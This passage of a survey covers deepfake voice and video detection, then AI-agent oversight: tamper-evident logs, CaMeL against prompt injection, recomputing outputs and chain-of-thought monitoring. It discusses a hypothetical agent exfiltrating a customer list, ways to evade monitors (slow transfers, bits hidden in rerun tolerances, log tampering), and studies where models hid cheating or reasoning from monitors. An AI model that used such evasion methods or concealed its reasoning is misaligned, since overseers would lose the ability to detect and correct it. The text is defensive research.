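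The 36 markers and T27 rank in opposite orders under the two meanings of "outlast". Logistic regression on the markers lost 3.3 points, while T27 lost 10.1. But on 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake recordings from the unfamiliar sources, the markers would misclassify about 655 and T27 about 267.

The markers' loss is small partly because they started so close to chance. A detector with an EER of 29.47% can lose only about 20 points before it is no better than chance, while T27 can lose nearly 47. The markers lost 16% of their lead over chance and T27 lost 22%, so the two are nearly equal on this measure. The SVM improved on unfamiliar data, but it was the least accurate detector in the table.

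Ratios can mislead in the other direction, because a very low starting error makes a later increase look large. The fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 detector had a ratio seven times worse than RawNet2's, although it made fewer than half as many errors on In-the-Wild.

The rows also measure different kinds of change. The ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5 evaluation sets already contain attacks missing from training, so "familiar" there means the same recording conditions rather than the same attacks. OC-Softmax was tested on new attacks but not on a new source of genuine speech, which is a much easier change than moving to In-the-Wild. The marker and breathing tests have the flaws described in the previous section.

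Blue and colleagues' vocal-tract detector is missing because they published no EER. The microphone-array and distance checks are also missing, because their developers reported accuracy or AUC and because the tests need several microphones or video.

### Different kinds on the same data

No one seems to have published a study that tests all these kinds of detector on the same unseen attacks. Zhu and colleagues came closest in their SLIM experiments. They tested artifact detectors, frozen and fine-tuned pretrained models, and SLIM on the same four collections after training on ASVspoof 2019, but included no detector based on a physical constraint.

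The 2021 deepfake task allows a rough comparison. A detector using Warren and colleagues' measurements of pitch and voice irregularities did about as well as the RawNet2 baseline. The original SLIM had an EER of 8.3% and BreathNet 1.87%, though their developers could use the published test data.

MLAAD allows a similar comparison, although each team used a different version or selection of it. The 36 markers had an EER of 32.77% and RawNet2 had 33.9%, even though RawNet2 was trained only on the much older 2019 data. SLIM had 13.5%, and the detector with the best overall average in Lopez and colleagues' study had 4.42%. On both collections, bodily measurements did about as well as an older artifact detector and much worse than detectors that started from large models of genuine speech.

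The exception is Layton and colleagues' small test on whole news articles, where breathing statistics did better than a wav2vec 2.0 detector.

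## How attackers meet or imitate a constraint, and what makes that costly

An invariant is useful only if it is hard for a forger to reproduce. Forgers often avoid that difficulty by reusing genuine material that already has the invariant. For example, someone with a recording of the speaker needs only a loudspeaker to reproduce the speaker's breaths, pitch irregularities and the effect of their throat on the sound.

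### Constraints that come with the material

Replay attacks leave little to detect except by tests for a live speaker, such as those that use pop noise or microphone arrays. *The Attacker's Perspective on Automatic Speaker Verification* (Das, Tian and colleagues, 2020) describes an analysis in which replays made with high-quality devices in a quiet place were particularly hard to detect.

Unit selection strings together recorded pieces of the target's speech, so it breaks constraints only at the joins and in the intonation of the whole sentence. This helps explain why such an old method was the hardest attack to detect in 2015 and again in the closed condition of ASVspoof 5.

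Voice conversion keeps the timing and pauses of the source recording, and probably the match between its words and emotion. Some systems filter the original waveform and so keep more of its detail than a vocoder, which builds a new one. Das and colleagues cite a study suggesting that filtered speech may be harder to detect than speech from a traditional vocoder. This fits the results on A17, the hardest attack to detect in 2019.

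A human mimic passes every test for a live speaker but lacks the target's anatomy. According to Das and colleagues, impersonators tend to copy accent, melody and choice of words, while speaker verifiers measure the spectrum. In one study they cite, attackers used a verifier to find the targets whose voices were closest to their own, but trying to imitate those targets didn't raise the attackers' scores. Speaker verification can therefore catch mimics that liveness tests miss.

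### The heartbeat in a fake video

Researchers can directly measure how much a deepfake video inherits from the original person by comparing the pulse in the fake with a sensor's record of that person's pulse. Each heartbeat changes the amount of blood in the facial skin, which changes the skin's color. The change is too faint for people to notice, but software can recover the pulse from ordinary video, a technique called remote photoplethysmography (rPPG). The developers of several deepfake detectors reasoned that a synthesized face has no blood flow and so should show no pulse.

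*A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Facial Recognition with RGB Cameras* explains that a high-quality video replay still shows the real person's pulse, so pulse tests can catch photographs and most masks but only low-quality replays. A face swap raises the same problem because it places a new identity on a video of a real person whose skin color was changing with each heartbeat.

Yang, Ouzar and Boubchir (2026), in *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues*, measured how much of the pulse remains in manipulated videos. They started with 198 videos of 81 people, filmed while a contact sensor recorded each person's pulse. From these they made 594 face swaps and 594 motion transfers, in which software animates a person's face with movements from another video. They then used a neural network to estimate the pulse from each video and compared the estimates with the sensor's readings.

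| Video | Average heart-rate error, beats per minute | Correlation with the sensor's waveform | Correlation between the frequency spectra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.13 | 0.753 | 0.820 |
| Face swap | 5.70 | 0.672 | 0.702 |
| Motion transfer | 12.51 | 0.474 | 0.341 |

The face swaps kept much of the pulse, so a detector that only checks for a plausible heartbeat would probably accept many of them. Motion transfer destroyed most of the pulse. The waveform correlation may overstate how much was left, because it is the best match over all possible time shifts, and two unrelated pulses with similar rates can line up fairly well.

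The high accuracy reported for pulse-based detectors is puzzling if some fakes have a pulse. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, Harraq and Aldwairi (2026) investigated what such detectors learn, concentrating on talking-face fakes, which animate a single still image to match an audio track. A still image has no pulse to pass on, so a pulse test should work best on these fakes.

A simple measure of color change over time separated real videos from these fakes with an AUC of 0.998. A network designed to extract the pulse reached only 0.869, although it should have done better if the difference were in the pulse. The simple measure also had an AUC of 0.998 when Harraq and Aldwairi applied it to the background, where there is no skin. It worked better with frequencies above the range of human heart rates than with frequencies inside that range.

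They then altered the color signals of the fakes without retraining the classifiers. Adding an artificial pulse raised the share of fakes that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%. Filtering out the fastest flicker raised it to 97%, because the classifiers were detecting flicker, a generation artifact.

To find out where the flicker came from, Harraq and Aldwairi used two generators to reanimate real videos from each video's first frame. A classifier could tell the results from the originals with an AUC of up to 0.931. When one of the generators rebuilt each frame from itself, the AUC was 0.582, close to chance. Flicker therefore seems to arise when software generates a sequence from a single image, although the flicker in the talking-face fakes was much stronger and may also have had other causes. The classifiers also learned to recognize which collection a video came from, and labeled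 more than 99% of the real videos in another collection as fake.

These were new classifiers built in the style of published ones. The one published pulse detector that Harraq and Aldwairi could run had an AUC of only 0.575 on the talking-face fakes, so the result doesn't prove that every earlier system relied on flicker. But it does show that a detector designed around a biological signal may not be using that signal. Speech researchers could borrow the background test by checking whether a measurement of the throat separates real recordings from fakes equally well in stretches where nobody is speaking or breathing. If it does, the measurement is picking up something other than the throat.

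The table lists what each type of attack reuses and which constraints it is likely to keep or break. The entries on pulse are based on the measurements above, and most of the others follow from how the attacks work.

| Attack | Material reused | Constraints kept | Constraints broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A whole recording of the target | Vocal tract, breathing, pitch irregularities, fit between words and voice | Puffs of air at the microphone, the way sound spreads from a mouth, answers to new prompts |
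| Unit selection | Short pieces of the target's speech | Vocal tract and pitch irregularities within each piece | Smooth joins, natural melody and breathing across the sentence |
| Voice conversion | Another person's performance | Timing, pauses, fit between words and emotion | Fine detail of the waveform, if a vocoder rebuilds it |
| Text-to-speech | No particular performance | Whatever the model has learned to generate | Whatever it has not |
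| Human mimic | The mimic's own body | All signs of a live speaker | The target's individual anatomy |
| Face swap | A video of another person | Much of that person's pulse | Some of the pulse's strength and regularity |
| Motion transfer | One person's appearance, another's movements | Natural movement of the head and face | Most of the pulse |
| Talking face | One still image | Appearance | Pulse, steady color from frame to frame |

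### Playing a fake through a loudspeaker

Attackers can also send a fake through a physical process that genuine recordings often go through. In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) played synthetic and genuine speech through loudspeakers and re-recorded it, using 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. The speech covered six languages, and the synthetic speech came from four text-to-speech systems. This gave them 52,320 recordings, half of them fake. They then ran six publicly available detectors on the original and re-recorded files. The table shows the four detectors that did best on the originals.

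| Detector | EER, original files | EER, re-recorded files |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST | 10.6% | 24.8% |
| TCM-ADD | 13.3% | 37.3% |
| RawGAT-ST | 19.8% | 40.2% |
| RawNet2 | 25.9% | 43.1% |

The team retrained the best of these designs on five different datasets. The most successful version had an EER of 4.7% on the original files and 18.2% on the re-recorded ones. At a fixed threshold, nearly all the new errors were missed fakes. The detector correctly classified 98.3% of the genuine originals and 97.7% of the genuine re-recordings. Re-recording reduced its detection rate from 100% to 59.4% for fakes made with the synthesizer XTTS v2, and from 82.6% to 40.7% for those made with Bark.

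The loudspeaker, the room and the second microphone seem to have weakened the traces of synthesis without adding anything the detector flagged. Background noise can't be the main cause, because adding artificial noise to the original files changed the detection rates by at most about three percentage points. Unlike noise, echoes and the equipment's uneven response reshape the sound itself.

As a defense, Müller and colleagues measured how each setup altered sound and applied those alterations to the training data. This brought the EER on re-recorded files down to about 11%, still more than twice the original 4.7%. A real defender would probably do worse, because these alterations came from the same setups as the test recordings, and a real defender wouldn't know in advance which room an attacker will use.

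Re-recording a fake has drawbacks for the attacker. The detector tended to miss more fakes when the sound quality was lower, so the recordings that hid synthesis best often sounded worst. Playing the fake through a loudspeaker also adds physical evidence of the loudspeaker. A bank that controls the microphone could look for that evidence, so an attacker who evaded an artifact detector would still face a liveness test. A newsroom checking an online clip can't rely on such a test, because people often re-record genuine speech from a television or a phone. A test for loudspeakers would have flagged every genuine re-recording in this study.

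### Filters tuned to fool a detector

The Malafide and Malacopula filters in ASVspoof 5 hide a fake more directly, because attackers tune them on the responses of a detector or verifier. The filters appeared only in the evaluation set, so no team could train on them.

Many adversarial attacks compute a new alteration for each recording. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) instead uses one filter for each type of spoofing attack, regardless of the recording's words or length. The filter preserves the speaker's voice and the quality of the speech. In tests, it raised detectors' error rates about tenfold, even when the attacker couldn't see how the detectors worked. Systems that included a detector built on a self-supervised speech model were more resistant.

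The challenge results are broadly similar. Adding Malafide to a text-to-speech attack substantially raised the detection cost for the better half of the closed-condition entries. Malacopula, which targets the speaker verifier, degraded stand-alone detectors less, but in the track for complete systems, the attacks that included it raised the median cost by more than 0.1. In the open condition, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial attacks were still generally the hardest group, but only by a small margin.

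The attackers had access only to the stand-in detectors and verifiers that Wang and colleagues provided, not to the contestants' own systems, so their attacks had to transfer from one detector to another.

Shared cues are the simplest explanation for why attacks transfer between detectors. If two detectors rely on the same irregularity at high frequencies, an attacker who hides it from one also hides it from the other. The contestants likely learned the same cues as the stand-ins, because both were trained on the ASVspoof 5 training set and many teams used similar network designs. Wang and colleagues consider this growing uniformity a problem because it limits innovation. It probably also helps attackers, since one stand-in can then represent many targets.

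Attacks fail to transfer between detectors that rely on different cues. The winning closed-condition entry detected two of the filtered attacks, one of which combined both filters, better than their unfiltered versions. An alteration that hides a fake from one detector can evidently expose it to another. This may also be why pretrained models were harder to fool. They were trained on far more speech than the stand-ins, so they have more cues to use.

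Training a detector on adversarial examples helps, but mostly against the kind of attack used in training. In one experiment that Das and colleagues list, small alterations cut a detector's accuracy from 99.97% to 48.32%, and retraining raised it to 93.76%. They warn that such defenses may be less effective once the attacker changes the settings. Attacks are also harder when the sound has to be played aloud. Müller and colleagues note that the loudspeaker and microphone can erase or distort the alteration, so an attack needs specialized techniques to survive playback.

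### A ceiling for every detector

All these attacks make fakes harder to distinguish from genuine recordings. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on how well any detector can tell two sources apart, and that limit falls as the sources become more similar. The paper is about text, but the theorem holds for any two sources, including genuine and fake speech.

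The limit depends on the total variation distance, or TV. Consider every possible test that flags some recordings and accepts the rest. For each test, subtract the share of genuine recordings it flags from the share of fakes it flags. TV is the largest difference that any test can achieve. It is 0 if genuine and fake recordings follow exactly the same distribution, and 1 if they never overlap. It follows directly that at any threshold

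share of fakes caught ≤ share of genuine recordings flagged + TV

The share of fakes caught also can't exceed 1. Averaging this limit over all possible false-alarm rates, from 0 to 1, gives a ceiling for the AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The table covers other TV values and shows the most fakes a detector could catch while flagging only 1% of genuine recordings.

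| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most fakes caught with 1% of genuine recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text will fall as generators improve. They estimated TV for four sizes of the language model GPT-2 and found that it was lower for larger models. Estimating TV for full texts isn't practical, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This hides any difference between words in the same group, so the true TV could be much larger than their estimates. The trend supports their argument, but it doesn't show that any real generator is close to undetectable.

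The ceiling applies to constraint-based detectors too, because they also turn a recording into a number and compare it with a threshold. Measuring the throat can't create a difference that isn't in the recording, and it ignores any other differences that are. On any fixed set of genuine and fake recordings, the best possible detector limited to one property can therefore never beat the best possible detector that can use everything. As this would lead us to expect, large pretrained models far outperform bodily measurements in the challenge results.

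A defender can raise the limit on detection accuracy by collecting more evidence. A fake that matches genuine speech in a single audio file may not match it across the signals from six microphones. An unpredictable prompt has a similar effect. Liveness tests benefit from this extra evidence, but it would help a detector trained on fakes just as much.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the ceiling is less discouraging when a defender has many samples from the same source. For example, a social network checking whether an account is a bot can examine hundreds of posts. If the two distributions differ at all, the TV between sets of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow.

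Suppose that 60% of genuine clips and 40% of fakes contain an audible breath, and that the detector uses nothing else. The total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake clips is then 0.2, and the detector classifies a single clip correctly 60% of the time. If the defender has several independent clips from one source and goes by the majority, accuracy rises to about 85% with 25 clips and 98% with 101. The number of clips needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV to 0.1 would require about four times as many.

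This argument is weakest for voices in its assumption that the clips are independent. The clips from one phone call share a speaker, a microphone and perhaps a synthesizer. If a customer rarely breathes audibly, the hundredth clip will be as misleading as the first. An attacker can also mix genuine and fake clips, or make just one call. The reply is convincing for a platform with a long history of recordings from an account, but much less so for a bank that must decide during a single conversation.

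Both results also concern an ideal detector that knows the distributions of genuine and fake samples. A defender facing an unseen attack doesn't know the distribution of the fakes, so a large TV means only that some test would work, and the defender still has to find it. A rule based only on genuine speech has an advantage here, as long as future fakes still violate it.

### Which differences generators remove

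TV measures how much genuine and fake recordings differ at one moment, but not which differences will last. Which ones last depends largely on whether anyone building generators has a reason to remove them.

Das and colleagues point out that most developers of speech synthesis and voice conversion want the voice to sound natural and resemble the target, not to defeat security systems. Listeners notice a flat melody and missing breaths, which is probably why newer generators handle both better. Speaker verifiers are especially vulnerable because many cloning systems use the same kind of numerical voice summary that verifiers use, so developers who improve the likeness also improve the attack.

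Listeners don't complain when the implied throat is too narrow or a nasal resonance is slightly off, so developers have less reason to fix such properties, and a constraint-based detector could rely on them for longer. This protection is limited, because a model that learns to predict recorded speech in ever finer detail may reproduce properties its designers never thought about. Face swaps, for example, carried over a pulse from the video even though nobody had tried to include one.

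A successful detector can create the missing incentive to match its features. Das and colleagues describe speech synthesizers whose developers added a spoofing detector's output to the training objective. The synthesizers became better at fooling the detector and their speech quality also improved, so the developers gave up nothing by matching the detector's features.

If one attacker spent the 130 days that Blue and colleagues give for training a vocoder and then put it online, every later attacker could use it with almost no effort. A property keeps hindering attackers only if each attack must repeat the work of reproducing it, or if an attack that reproduces it no longer achieves its purpose.

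### Features an attack can't do without

Researchers who detect malicious PDF files have studied such lasting properties. A PDF can contain program code, and a malicious one has to run its code to do harm. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a feature as conserved if changing only that feature would break the attack. The part of the file that starts the harmful code is often conserved, but the file's listed author is not, because the attacker can fill in any name.

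The team tested detectors that look for thousands of structural elements in a file. Their main attack, EvadeML, makes random changes to a malicious file, runs the result in an isolated computer to check that it still does harm, and repeats this until the detector accepts the file. The team ran the attack on 100 malicious files and counted how often it failed.

They also tried to make the detectors more robust by repeatedly generating evasive examples and adding them to the training data. Running the real attack is slow, so researchers commonly use a simplified attack that changes the detector's list of features directly, without producing a working file. This simplified attack can "evade" detection by deleting whatever makes the file harmful. Tong and colleagues prevented this by not allowing it to change conserved features.

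| Training | Attacks defeated, SL2013 detector | Attacks defeated, Hidost detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Simplified attacker, any feature can change | 62% | 70% |
| Simplified attacker, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| EvadeML itself | 96% | 98% |

With only eight of SL2013's 6,087 features held fixed, and seven of Hidost's 961, the training method that needs less computation achieved most of this improvement. The detectors trained this way also did well against attacks they had not trained on. They caught every file from one such attack, MalGAN, while the detectors trained on EvadeML in most cases caught none. Training against one attack gave the EvadeML detectors little protection against others, much as spoofing detectors trained on one family of fakes often fail on another.

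Ordinary statistics did poorly at identifying conserved features. When the team used a standard method to pick the eight features most useful for separating malicious files from harmless ones, only three were conserved. Many of the others reflected what the team calls attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name. Like generation artifacts, those features work well until an attacker has a reason to be careful.

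Human judgment was unreliable too. When the team fixed only the features related to JavaScript, the obvious choice for an expert, they defeated every EvadeML attack on SL2013 but only 53% of those on Hidost.

A detector that used only the eight conserved features defeated EvadeML every time, but it was impractical because it missed 11% of malicious files at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless ones. These features are hard for an attacker to drop, but they aren't good evidence of an attack because harmless files can contain the same elements.

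Relying on conserved features alone could also fail completely. In another test, on the PDFRate detector, the team exploited a flaw in the software that read the files, and a version using only conserved features caught nothing. The harmful elements were still in the files, but the detector could no longer recognize them. A version that used all the features, and had been trained with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%. An attack may therefore need a property but still be able to hide it from the software that measures it.

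Most of the invariants used in voice detection are not conserved features in this sense. Natural breaths, realistic jitter and a plausible throat make a fake a better impersonation, so adding them doesn't conflict with the fraudster's goal. Some of today's fakes lack them because current tools don't produce them. The same is true of the pulse in a talking-face video.

Other properties conflict with the attack itself. An old recording can't contain the answer to an unpredictable prompt, but this rules out only replay attacks. Conserved features in PDFs are also tied to a method, and 14% of the malicious files in the study did their harm without JavaScript. A property shared by every method has to follow from the attacker's goal.

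The fraudsters who imitated a chief executive's voice in 2019 needed a payment to an account they could use, however good their imitation was. A check on transfers to unfamiliar accounts would therefore have worked whichever synthesizer they chose. But it would also delay many honest payments to new suppliers, and it wouldn't stop a caller who wanted a password instead of money.

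## Which traces an AI agent's misconduct must leave

A voice fraudster needs a payment to arrive somewhere, and an AI agent's misconduct can have similar requirements. An agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, such as a database search or an email program, and other systems can record many of those calls.

Suppose a company has an agent write a monthly sales summary from its customer database and email it to a manager. The agent also sends the customer list, a two-gigabyte file, to an outside address. It may have followed an instruction that somebody planted in a document it read, an attack known as prompt injection, or training may have left it with aims that its developers didn't intend. In either case, a monitor's value depends on what the copying requires, who records it and how hard it would be to disguise.

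### Limits of the comparison with speech

Engineers build most of the constraints on an AI agent, whereas those that the vocal tract places on speech are fixed by nature. Engineers can add a constraint wherever they need one, but a defender against fake speech can do so only by controlling the microphone or the speaker's prompt. However, engineers can also remove a constraint by accident, for example by granting an extra permission or switching to a new kind of model, and the constraints they build can have bugs.

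The monitor also has a different task from a spoofing detector, which only has to determine where a recording came from. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can judge, from a system's actions and other evidence, whether it is doing what they wanted. The same agent could copy the same list with the same tool for an authorized backup, so the act alone may not reveal the theft, and someone must already have specified what the agent is allowed to do.

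Agents also have no stable counterpart to genuine speech, because an agent's normal behavior changes with each new model and each new task.

The largest difference is that the agent itself can adapt. It may know about the monitor, and training can favor behavior that gets past it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model that had learned from training on programming tasks to cheat and to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning. A monitor reading that reasoning flagged 1.4% of the solutions that cheated and 2.9% of those that didn't, which is worse than flagging at random. The paper also reproduced a case in which documents that described a monitor and threatened a shutdown taught a model to conceal its reasons, although the documents contained no examples of concealed reasoning and nobody rewarded the model for it.

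### Records kept out of the agent's reach

To steal the customer list, the agent has to read it, have permission to use both the database and an outgoing connection, and send about two gigabytes. The database can record the read, the permission system can record the permissions, and the network gateway can record the transfer. Similarly, a payment provider can record what an agent spends. None of these records depends on the agent's account of what it did.

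The most obvious way for the agent to hide the theft is to send the list slowly. If it normally sends five megabytes a day and an extra 10% would go unnoticed, sending the whole list would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years. A one-megabyte file of the most valuable customers would take two days, and a password would fit in a single message. Traffic volume therefore strongly limits the theft of bulky data but hardly limits the theft of a small secret.

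The records are useful only if the agent can't alter them. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and keeping the log in append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds hash chaining. A hash function H turns any record into a short fingerprint, and each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

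hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the agent rewrites Tuesday's entry about a database search, that entry's fingerprint changes, and so do the fingerprints of all later entries. An agent with full control of the log could recalculate them all, but the new chain wouldn't match a fingerprint that the company had already sent to an outside party. To avoid a mismatch, the agent would have to change the entry before the company sent out a fingerprint that covered it.

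A hash chain protects only what somebody has entered in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and results, along with its reasoning and the plans it rejected. When several agents work together, it makes their coordinator responsible for keeping the trail coherent. Current practice falls short of this. *Authorization Architectures* notes that a US government cybersecurity center has named the integrity of audit trails as a gap and called for logs that agents can't tamper with. The paper also warns that a complete log can contain personal data the agent has retrieved. In our example, the log might hold a second copy of the customer list, which would make the log worth stealing.

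Even a perfect log may be ambiguous. If the agent's job includes emailing people outside the company, an unauthorized disclosure will appear in the log as a database search and an email, just as its ordinary work does. Like some conserved features in PDFs, this trace also occurs in harmless cases. It becomes evidence only when somebody compares the attachment and the recipient with what the agent was allowed to send and to whom.

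Greater capability doesn't make a customer list any smaller, but it can help an agent tamper with the systems that measure how much data it sends. Forkast, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and write working exploits without human guidance. It may therefore be able to reach logs that last year's agents could not. Recording traffic on separate equipment that the agent has no connection to should protect the log better than a file permission on the agent's own machine.

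### Restricting where data can go

An alternative is to design the system so that the forbidden copy fails. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for agents that read untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, which ordinary software then runs. When a step requires reading a document, the software passes the document to a separate, quarantined model that can extract information but can't call tools. An instruction planted in the document reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't change the plan.

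Even with the two models separated, planted text could change the data a plan uses. If the plan is to email the summary to the address in the meeting notes, planted text could replace that address with the attacker's. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and the people who may read it, and checks the labels before each tool call. The table shows how this could work in our example if only the database administrators may read the customer list.

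| Value | Permitted readers | Email to the manager | Email to an outside address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published price list | Anyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| This month's sales figures | Sales staff | Allowed | Blocked |
| Customer list | Database administrators | Blocked | Blocked |
| Number of customers, counted from the list | Database administrators | Blocked | Blocked |

Rewording the planted instruction doesn't help the attacker, because the check doesn't depend on the wording. But a classifier that looks for injected instructions learns what known injections look like, much as an artifact detector learns the marks of known synthesizers, so an attacker can keep rephrasing until a version gets through. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that such defenses offer no formal guarantees and remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. It reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the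 attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with comparable performance on the agent's tasks.

Limiting which programs the agent can use is weaker protection than checking each value, as CaMeL does. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an isolated agent may send email, a planted instruction can still get data out in a plausible message. The paper also finds weaknesses in CaMeL. Its plans are written in a restricted form of Python, whose flexibility makes it difficult to prove in advance where data can flow.

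The last row of the table shows another drawback. The number of customers may be harmless, but it falls under the same restrictions as the list. Somebody has to decide which results are safe to release, and each exception could let data leak.

CaMeL's defense also depends on the planning model trying to do what the user asked. If the planner itself tries to steal the list, quarantining documents won't help, but the labels might, depending on the policy. A policy that limits the list to permitted readers would still block the email, while one that trusts any address the planner writes would let it through. The AgentDojo results cover planted instructions, so they provide little evidence about a planner that misbehaves on its own.

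*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, expects the loss of usefulness to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The restriction would still hold for these stronger models, as long as they can't break the software that enforces it.

### Recomputing the model's output

An auditor can also rerun the model. If the company stored the model's inputs, its version and the random numbers used to choose each word, the rerun should produce the same text. Any difference would mean that something other than the recorded model produced or altered the message.

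Recomputation catches only some versions of the theft. If an intruder, or an agent that has gained control of the server, adds customer data to messages after the model has written them, the rerun won't contain the data and the messages won't match. But if the model itself included the data, the rerun will include it too, and the match will show only that the record of the model's output is authentic, not that the output was permitted.

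In practice, honest reruns often fail to match. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of addition inside a language model often depends on how many other requests the server is handling. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that the same model, with the same input and random numbers, can give different outputs on different graphics cards, so a mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing.

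Engineers can remove much of this variation. *DiFR* cites work in which specially written routines gave identical results as long as the model, software and hardware stayed the same. Checking an output then takes only one rerun and a test for exact equality. *Vosti* (2026) warns that these routines alone are not enough, because the software that groups requests and stores intermediate results can also change the output. Many real services also run on several types of hardware, which makes exact matching harder.

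An auditor who can't get exact matches has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide data in them. Suppose the auditor accepts either of two words wherever the model rates them almost equally, and this happens once in every 100 words. Each choice can carry one bit, so 1,000 words can hide at most 10 bits. At that rate, hiding the 16 billion bits of the customer list would take 1.6 trillion words, while a 128-bit encryption key would take only 12,800. As with network traffic, the limit constrains bulky data far more than small secrets.

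The auditor can rerun a sample of messages instead of all of them. Checking a random 1% would have a 63% chance of catching an intruder who altered 100 messages, but only a 1% chance of catching one who altered a single message. This constraint shouldn't weaken as models improve, since the arithmetic is the same for any model. But it depends on the stored inputs, including everything the tools returned, so the auditor also needs an unaltered log.

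### Reasoning too long to do silently

An agent might copy the customer list with one tool call, but doing it without setting off alarms takes planning. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model has to write its reasoning out when the reasoning is long enough.

The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. To produce each token, which is a word or part of a word, a transformer passes information upward through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. Suppose one pass through the stack allows 50 steps of reasoning, each depending on the last. A plan with 500 such steps needs at least ten passes, so the model has to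 write tokens along the way.

Under this argument, a model may need to write very little text, and people may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect the text to be readable because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. They acknowledge that a model could write the harmless part of its reasoning and keep the incriminating part hidden. They also distinguish reasoning that a model has to write from reasoning it only tends to write. A model might stop writing the second kind if training or knowledge of a monitor gave it a reason to.

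We don't yet know whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In our example, developers could ask the model to plan the covert copying and make it answer immediately. If it succeeds, innocent-looking reasoning on the job is only weak evidence that it isn't planning to do the same there.

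Early measurements supported the argument. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked models to solve a difficult question in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. Two Gemini models struggled to do this without a monitor detecting it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported a broader test of 13 models. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and telling them about a monitor raised this only slightly. A model that can't follow a style instruction in its reasoning seems unlikely to be good at hiding a plan there, though the two tasks are different.

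### Necessary reasoning that leaves things out

A model may have to write out its reasoning and still omit what matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models hard classification problems, such as diagnosing a thyroid condition from 22 facts about a patient. They selected cases where the reasoning was necessary, meaning the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. They then removed one fact at a time and measured how much less often the model was right.

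Let p₁ be the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it. The fact must have influenced at least this fraction of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 500 times in 1,000 with the fact and 380 times without it, R is 120/500, or 24%. The written reasoning should then mention the fact's influence in at least 24% of the correct answers.

In the model Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a fact about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. To check whether the model could have applied these facts only after reasoning, Bürger and colleagues added each fact only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. Sex then had 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine fact had 14%. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the reasoning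 without being mentioned in it.

The tasks were harmless and the models fairly small, with at most 31 billion parameters. A patient's sex may also influence many small judgments without the model ever thinking about it, whereas stealing data over several days takes deliberate steps. Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning becomes reliable only when the misconduct itself requires long, dedicated reasoning. By that standard, a monitor has a fair chance of catching an elaborate plan to copy the customer list, but much less chance of catching a slight tendency to add one extra recipient. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a similar result from the MonitorBench benchmark, where monitoring worked less well when a hidden cue affected mainly the final answer.

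Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that text can help a model even when it gives a reader no information. Adding meaningless filler before the answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on simple synthetic tasks. Some of the benefit may not come from extra reasoning, because in one test it remained even when the model couldn't connect the filler to the question. Baherwani and colleagues don't claim that filler would keep a monitor from detecting realistic misconduct.

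### How the need for written reasoning is shrinking

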